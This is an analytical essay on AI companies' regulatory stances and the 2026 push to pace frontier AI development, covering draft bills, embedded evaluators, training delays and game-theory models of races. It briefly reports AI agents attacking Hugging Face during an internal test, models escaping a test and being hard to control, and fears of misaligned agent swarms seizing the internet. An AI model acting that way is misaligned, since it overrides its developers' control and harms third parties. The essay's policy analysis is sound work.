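David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and challenged Amodei again after the call for a slowdown in September 2026. LeCun and Huang have made similar accusations. The most persuasive version of the charge is that Amodei may sincerely fear biological weapons and still consider the rules his company already follows to be the sensible ones.

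Such rules can protect a large company because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. Suppose compliance costs each covered company $50 million a year, a made-up figure. Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on compliance, based on its sales rate in the first half of 2026, while a challenger with $600 million in annual revenue would spend more than 8%.

The rules might also burden open-weight models most, and these compete with Anthropic's on price. Under the framework, an agency could judge a model by the risk that remains after its safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own computers can cite classifiers and account checks as safeguards, but the maker of an open model cannot. An agency could also order a company to restrict a model after release, which the maker of an open model could not do. Finally, regulators would depend on the leading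 companies for access to models and for much of the expertise needed to test them, and all of this could happen without a conspiracy.

The usual reply is that the framework exempts small firms. It does, but it would still cover a start-up that had grown into a serious competitor. Exempting more small firms would also leave the public less protected from them, because a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and attackers could use that model instead of a regulated one. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

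A second reply is that any effective rule would help Anthropic in this way. If careful companies lose business to careless ones, a law that binds them all removes the disadvantage. The careful companies gain, but so does everyone who would have faced the added danger. Anthropic's benefiting from a rule therefore does not show that the rule is bad, or that Anthropic wants it for the wrong reason.

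The two explanations do lead us to expect somewhat different behaviour.

| Question | If self-interest is the main motive | If fear of the danger is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Mostly other companies | The proposer too, even if it could lose a product launch |
| Are small firms exempt? | Only those too small to compete | Yes, unless their models are dangerous |
| Does the proposer back stricter bills? | Only if it already meets their requirements | Yes, including bills that would constrain it |

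### What the companies have supported and paid for

Anthropic has a better record on state laws than its rivals, though not a perfect one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Amodei wrote two public letters about it and says he had mixed feelings about the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to back its successor, SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. SB 53 makes the biggest developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. These laws mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, so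 its support fits either explanation.

A Massachusetts bill would go further by making developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over the bill. If capture fully explained Anthropic's position, we might expect the other companies to welcome such rules too, since they could also afford to comply. Their resistance suggests that they expect the rules to cost them more than they would gain from having fewer competitors.

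The companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic's donation shows that it wanted rules, but a company seeking rules that favoured it would have done the same.

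In Congress, the main bill came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LawAI, a research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state laws, and Trahan attributed her support to news of what Mythos could do. Their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

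Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Whether this counts for or against Anthropic depends on whether the company wanted a stronger or a weaker bill.

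### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but the two documents differ a good deal.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
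|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators register and certify themselves; AI companies may pay them |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including direct action by an agency | Only a court can do it |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state frontier AI laws, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
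| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may update guidance | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

A court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Fifty people is a low threshold, but the requirement that the risk be imminent may be hard to meet for biological weapons, because someone who used a model to plan an attack might need months of laboratory work before anybody was in danger. A judge could reasonably decide that releasing the model created no imminent risk.

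Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the company's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without such standards and licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in court, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it does not require the judge to weigh the harm of releasing the model. He thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

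Hashim also credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security and provisions for models that escape containment. Anthropic had already listed making the government go to court among its options in June. But it had chosen the option that constrained it least, and it had dropped its own condition for overriding state laws. That matters because, as Hashim observes in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, every strict state law gives more leverage to those who want a strict federal one.

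The draft does not fit the charge well as Sacks and LeCun make it. They accuse Anthropic of wanting heavy rules that would hold back competitors, but this bill would have been lenient with every large developer, including OpenAI and Google. It is better evidence of a simpler self-interest, that Anthropic wanted to limit what a government that had already treated it harshly could do to it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors would dislike the risk that an official could stop its next product. Lenient evaluators paid by the companies they assess would still count as capture in the broad sense, because the rules would serve the firms they regulate.

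Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that lawmakers had asked to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft for Congress need not contain everything a company wants. But he objects that a first offer becomes the starting point for bargaining, so Anthropic had signalled that it would accept very little. The criticism is fair, particularly since a stronger bill was already before the House.

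Anthropic has backed rules that would burden it, and has gone further than its rivals at the state level, but the one federal text it is known to have drafted would have protected it from the strongest power it had publicly asked the government to take. In November Amodei published five principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft, though principles commit a company to less than legal text does. If Anthropic's next bill lets an agency set standards for evaluators and leaves state laws in force until the agency has done so, the October draft will look more like a mistake than a statement of what the company wanted.

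## The September 2026 call to slow down, and what the companies then did

About a month before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Some of what he wanted requires a law or an international agreement, but a company can do the rest on its own at any time. The next three months therefore allow a comparison between what AI company leaders said and what their companies did.

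### From July to 12 September

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

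Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Fist and Khan note in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that the signatories included employees of every frontier AI company in the United States, and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported them. Signing required little of the signatories, since the request was addressed to the government. Some of those who signed added comments about how hard a slowdown would be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thought that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

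When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, it also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.) That same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". On 8 September it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes these events as a debate inside the company about how fast to go. From outside, OpenAI seemed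 to be asking for restraint while advertising its speed.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That figure is his personal judgement, but it was awkward for Anthropic because the company was preparing to sell shares.

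*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might slow down and that he wanted rival labs to do the same. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing its research, because it can use the freed computers to serve customers.

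Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Murphy reports that Altman and Musk backed it the same day. Hassabis endorsed it too.

### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to align and safeguard them and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

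The first step is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

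Evaluators can make a company's promise to slow down believable, although they do not slow development themselves. A company that suspects its rival of secretly training a stronger model has a reason to carry on, and an evaluator inside the rival could check whether the suspicion is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, this knowledge is not enough, because each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Companies would also need a reason to keep their promises, such as a penalty for breaking them or the knowledge that their rivals would then stop cooperating.

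The second step is meant to supply this. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments. Amodei suggested two kinds of limit, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). One was a cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable. The other was a rule blocking models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safety and security measures.

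The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei thought an agreement against obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder. He wanted to preserve the American lead over China, which limits how far the other two steps can go.

### What the call rested on

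One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down now was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The public had to rely on the companies' word for much of this. When Anthropic gave a similar warning in June, some outside scientists were unimpressed. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, called it a "hype train". Another critic, Giansiracusa, said that Anthropic's evidence, an increase in AI-written code, suggested only that the technology was helpful, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. His objection is reasonable, because a company can write far more code without making better models any sooner.

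The evidence was stronger by the end of November, but the companies' accounts still differed. Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but its chief later credited self-improvement with some of its recent gains.

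Amodei's other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this timeline, and if no such attack happens, we may not know whether he was wrong or the companies' precautions worked.

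Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks, and returns to them when he discusses what countries might agree on, but neither kind of misuse is one of the two things he says convinced him. Anyone who cites the September call as evidence that AI will soon help terrorists make a plague is therefore citing it for something he did not argue there.

### Why misuse is a weaker reason to slow down

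An outsider can misuse a model only if they can get access to it. A company that fears bioterrorism can finish training a model, test it, and then add classifiers or keep it private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It does not have to slow the training of its next model, as long as nobody steals the current one. Loss of control can begin earlier, while the company is still testing a model or using it for its own research, so a decision about release may come too late to prevent it.

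A slowdown also does nothing about models that are already available, and the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly relied on those.

A slowdown could even leave defenders with less time. Suppose open models catch up with closed ones after four months, or about 17 weeks. If the leading closed companies slow down by six weeks and the makers of open models don't, a dangerous open model arrives on the same date as before. But defenders get the equivalent closed model six weeks later, so their head start falls to about 11 weeks. If the makers of open models depend on copying the leaders, their models would be delayed too, and defenders would keep their head start of about 17 weeks.

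The risk of misuse is still some reason to slow down. Governments could use the time to stockpile protective equipment and improve DNA screening, and companies could build better classifiers. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in the July statement's comments that new models were raising the stakes of both misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks, and that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. But slowing down works well against misuse only if nearly everyone does it, including the makers of open models, whereas a company can add safeguards to its own models without waiting for others.

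### Why wait for the government?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He thought product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a faulty product, should keep AI companies in check, and that they should not need government approval for their models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict liability rules were due to start on 9 December.

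Sacks is right that no law forces an AI company to go as fast as it can. Altman more or less conceded this when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before dealing with AI safety. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, and the public gains little if its rivals carry on. That is a good reason to ask for a law, but it doesn't justify doing nothing until one passes.

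Liability is less useful against catastrophes than against ordinary faults. A company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion released a model that caused $5 trillion in damage, it would have no financial reason to care about the last $4 trillion. Victims of an engineered epidemic might also be unable to show which model helped the attacker, or whether any did. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own.

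### Suspicion of a strategic retreat

Others suspected that the leading companies wanted to slow down while they were ahead. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its position and spends less on research. OpenAI had another possible motive, since it had already paused part of its training in August and would have benefited if its rivals had done the same.

A few days before Amodei's essay, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote that there was "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Anthropic's lenient draft bill fits his description quite well.

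This suspicion plausibly explains why a leader would call for a joint slowdown, but not why a company would delay its own models when its rivals had promised nothing, since the delay would give them a chance to catch up. The best test is whether the companies gave up anything on their own.

### Antitrust law, investors and absent rivals

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which generally treats agreements to limit output much like price-fixing. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both are right, because Altman's remark applies to what a company does alone, such as inviting evaluators in or delaying a model. It does not help much with a joint limit on training, without which each company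 has to guess what the others will do. A government could solve the problem by setting the limit itself.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock-market listings that might break records, although ABC News reports that OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. Investors are harder to satisfy because they expect fast growth when they buy shares at such prices. Anthropic also has to pay for the computing it has ordered. Cheng (2026) warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

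Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested that the AI industry might learn to define success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Shareholders have reason to fear a disaster that would destroy their company. But airlines became safe partly because regulators can ground their planes, so the comparison also supports the laws that Amodei wanted.

Several company heads had endorsed an essay, but none had signed an agreement, and Chinese developers had promised nothing. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That lead may justify a modest slowdown, but American companies would find it hard to sustain a long one if Chinese developers were catching up.

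### Evaluators and the White House Accord

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators in October, when it gave six people from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Altman had called the idea "great" in September and said that OpenAI would do it too, so this is one of the clearer examples of Amodei's race to the top. The practice is also another fairly undemanding one, because evaluators cannot stop a company from training or selling a model.

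On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

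Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should audit against are set.

The Accord could make companies more careful, but it does not pace development, because a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as before.

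### New models, new shares and unhappy employees

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The firm also found that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

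Anthropic's shares began trading in the same month. Around that time, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The accusation of inconsistency is fair, but such a varied group would be unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should slow down or stop issuing warnings.

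*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot check how many employees hold each view. But if the report is right, release dates are a poor guide to how fast the companies are progressing, since a company can use its best models to build better ones without releasing them.

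### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel proposing five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that it was now at its most dangerous stage.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
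| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks; the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described |
| Speed limit | The law prevents full recursive self-improvement |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach set levels of ability without matching safety and security measures |

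The power to block a training run goes further than Anthropic's October draft, under which only a court could block a model. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei also wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden states' frontier AI laws.

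In September, Amodei had left open whether to cap computing power or set thresholds for what models can do. He now preferred thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer, whereas a cap would slow careful and careless companies equally. But a cap, though cruder, is easier to check. A threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and Anthropic's own biology tests had been too ambiguous for that.

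On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they name no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Such a limit seems unlikely to survive competition, because the first company to exceed it would gain an advantage and face no penalty.

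### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It said that no security incident had caused the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

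The six-week delay to training is the best evidence that Anthropic meant what it said in September. It has specific dates, and it came just after the company gained public shareholders. Amodei called it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. But in September he had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. Anthropic would need about nine such delays to gain one year, and other companies would have to slow down too.

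The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future ones. This slows research only slightly, because researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster, for example, two weeks without it would set research back about three days. The wait may be more useful as a chance to find problems before a model helps build its successor, and Amodei said the period might get longer.

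Constantin (2026) lists other changes at Anthropic in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. In recent months dozens of its technical employees had switched from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards. The company was now reassigning more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people in its capabilities work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

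To reduce misuse, the company paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. This kind of restraint suits the risk of misuse because it keeps a model from customers without slowing its development. But the pause did not prevent the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. But he objects to the race to the top because, he argues, Anthropic's staying in front draws other companies into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, six weeks is a small gain compared with the harm from the acceleration.

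### Has AI development slowed?

Two companies have said they slowed their own training. OpenAI disclosed in its November essay that it had paused training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay.

| Action | What it holds back | Direct effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Training of its most capable models | Real while it lasted |
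| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Training of its next generation | At least six weeks for one company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of new models in research | Probably days per model |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Sales | Little or none |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing by themselves | None |
| White House Accord | Nothing by itself | None |

No public measurement shows that overall AI progress slowed between September and early December 2026. The November releases suggest it did not, since both companies were still improving their best models and OpenAI had made September's level of performance much cheaper.

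Those releases are an imperfect test, because the companies may have finished training the models before the slowdown began. A delay to pretraining affects products only months later, so the effect of Anthropic's delay would appear in 2027, if at all. The embedded evaluators could check sooner. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it may be able to report when each company started training its next model and how much computing power the training used. Unless outsiders publish figures like these, the public will have to rely on the companies' own claims that they have slowed down.

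## Models and experiments on when rivals slow down

When Anthropic delayed its pretraining and OpenAI paused training its most capable models, neither could be sure that its rivals would do the same. Game theorists have studied that problem for more than a decade. Their models help identify what a company's choice depends on, such as how large the risk is, who would bear it and what rivals can see, but they are far simpler than the AI industry and cannot predict what a particular company will do.

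In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first AI. They assumed it would be very powerful, so each team had a reason to finish first, even if that meant skimping on safety. They worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them could raise the danger, especially if winning depended more on taking risks than on skill. Surprisingly, they found that the danger also grew when the teams knew more about one another. One possible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it would have to drop to win.

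If this were true of AI companies, embedded evaluators might make things worse by revealing who is ahead. But the teams in this model choose only once and cannot react to one another. Real companies can change their speed at any time, and they may hesitate to speed up if they expect rivals to notice and respond.

### When two firms pace and when they race

Fudenberg and Koh built a model in which firms can react, and used it to ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The model is dated 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

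Two firms each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, disaster can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because the existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

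A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

As an invented example, suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 50% a year (α), that a racing rival lowers them by 30% (β), that safety advances at half of full speed (g), and that the risk is constant whenever AI is above the threshold. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep level with safety. Racing adds 10 percentage points to each firm's yearly growth but exposes it to a yearly risk of losing everything. If that risk is below 10%, both firms are better off racing, and neither would stick to a slower pace. In general, this cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β).

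When the risk is above 10%, both firms would prefer to slow to the safe pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race may not slow down. A leading firm that slowed would give up half of its 50% annual growth, or 25% a year, and would be safe only until its rival overtook it. So racing remains the best response to a racing rival until the risk exceeds 25% a year, which equals (1 − g)α.

| Yearly risk while AI is above the threshold | Stable outcome in the example |
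|---|---|
| Below 10% | Both firms race |
| 10% to 25% | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 25% | Both pace, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms slow. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, but if either speeds up, both race forever. A firm that is ahead may stop to let the other catch up, and then they advance together.

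Even firms willing to slow down will wait only so long for safety to catch up. If the firms in the example are evenly matched, discount future profits by 25% a year and face a 12% yearly risk, they will pause if safety can catch up within about seven months and keep racing if it would take longer. At a 20% yearly risk, they would wait about two years. A warning may therefore come too late to change what firms do, even if they all believe it.

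Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 5% and 12.5%, because firms would gain less by racing. Faster profit growth makes pacing harder, and doubling both profit rates doubles both cut-offs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Nobody knows how much of that came from better models, but if much of it did, a risk of a few per cent a year would be far too small to make a company slow down out of self-interest.

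The firms in the model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What hidden models change

AI companies often use a model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm can see what the other has built. During the delay, a firm can cheat by racing while its rival is still pacing, and by the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lasting lead.

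In the example, firms want to race when the yearly risk is below 10%, even if they learn of each other's progress very quickly. At 12%, pacing holds only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about 11 months. At 20%, that delay could be nearly six years, and above 25% pacing can hold however long it is.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by promptly telling outsiders what a company has built, so the company would gain less from sprinting in secret. Evaluators who report only on safety practices, or whose findings rivals never see, would not have this effect.

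Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden AI model creates no risk until its release. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which is evidence against that assumption. A hidden race could therefore be more dangerous than their analysis suggests.

### When fear of catastrophe makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He considers a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but that both sides suffer alike if the AI turns out to be uncontrollable.

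Suppose, with invented numbers, that whoever deploys first has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. The expected payoff is 70 − 300 = −230 for deploying first and 0 − 300 = −300 for letting the rival deploy first. Deploying first is better by 70, and the gap would still be 70 if each side lost a million, because the catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

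The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival deploys anyway. If waiting made the rival wait too, or gave safety researchers time to reduce the 30% risk, the size would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their model applies before a race begins and his once it is under way.

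Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter anyone, because the prize for winning remains. OpenAI halted a training run after its models escaped a test, which is some evidence against this, but the company soon went back to releasing stronger models.

He proposes that developers be liable for the harm they cause and that they share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser half the prize, neither would gain by deploying first. Liability cannot cover the largest catastrophes, so sharing the prize may be more realistic, if the companies can agree on it before they know who will win.

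### A race game with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe a race they ran online with paid participants. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

The participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In each round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

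Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race but did not affect the loser. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

To simplify, suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe, the maximum risk is 0.7, and the game lasts nine rounds. Two safe players split the prize of 100 and earn 9 points each along the way, for 59 each. If one of them switches to unsafe, that player wins the whole prize and earns 21.6 along the way, but has only a 30% chance of keeping any of this, so the expected payoff is 0.3 × 121.6 = 36.5. Two unsafe players can expect 0.3 × 68 = 20.4 each, and one who switches to safe loses the race and gets 5.4.

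| Player's strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 36.5 | 20.4 |

When both players are safe, switching to unsafe would lower a player's payoff from 59 to 36.5, so both stay safe. When both are unsafe, switching to safe would lower it from 20.4 to 5.4, so both keep racing. Both players would much prefer that both be safe, but neither can bring that about alone.

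Safety can hold only if the maximum risk is at least 0.515, and racing only if it is at most 0.921.

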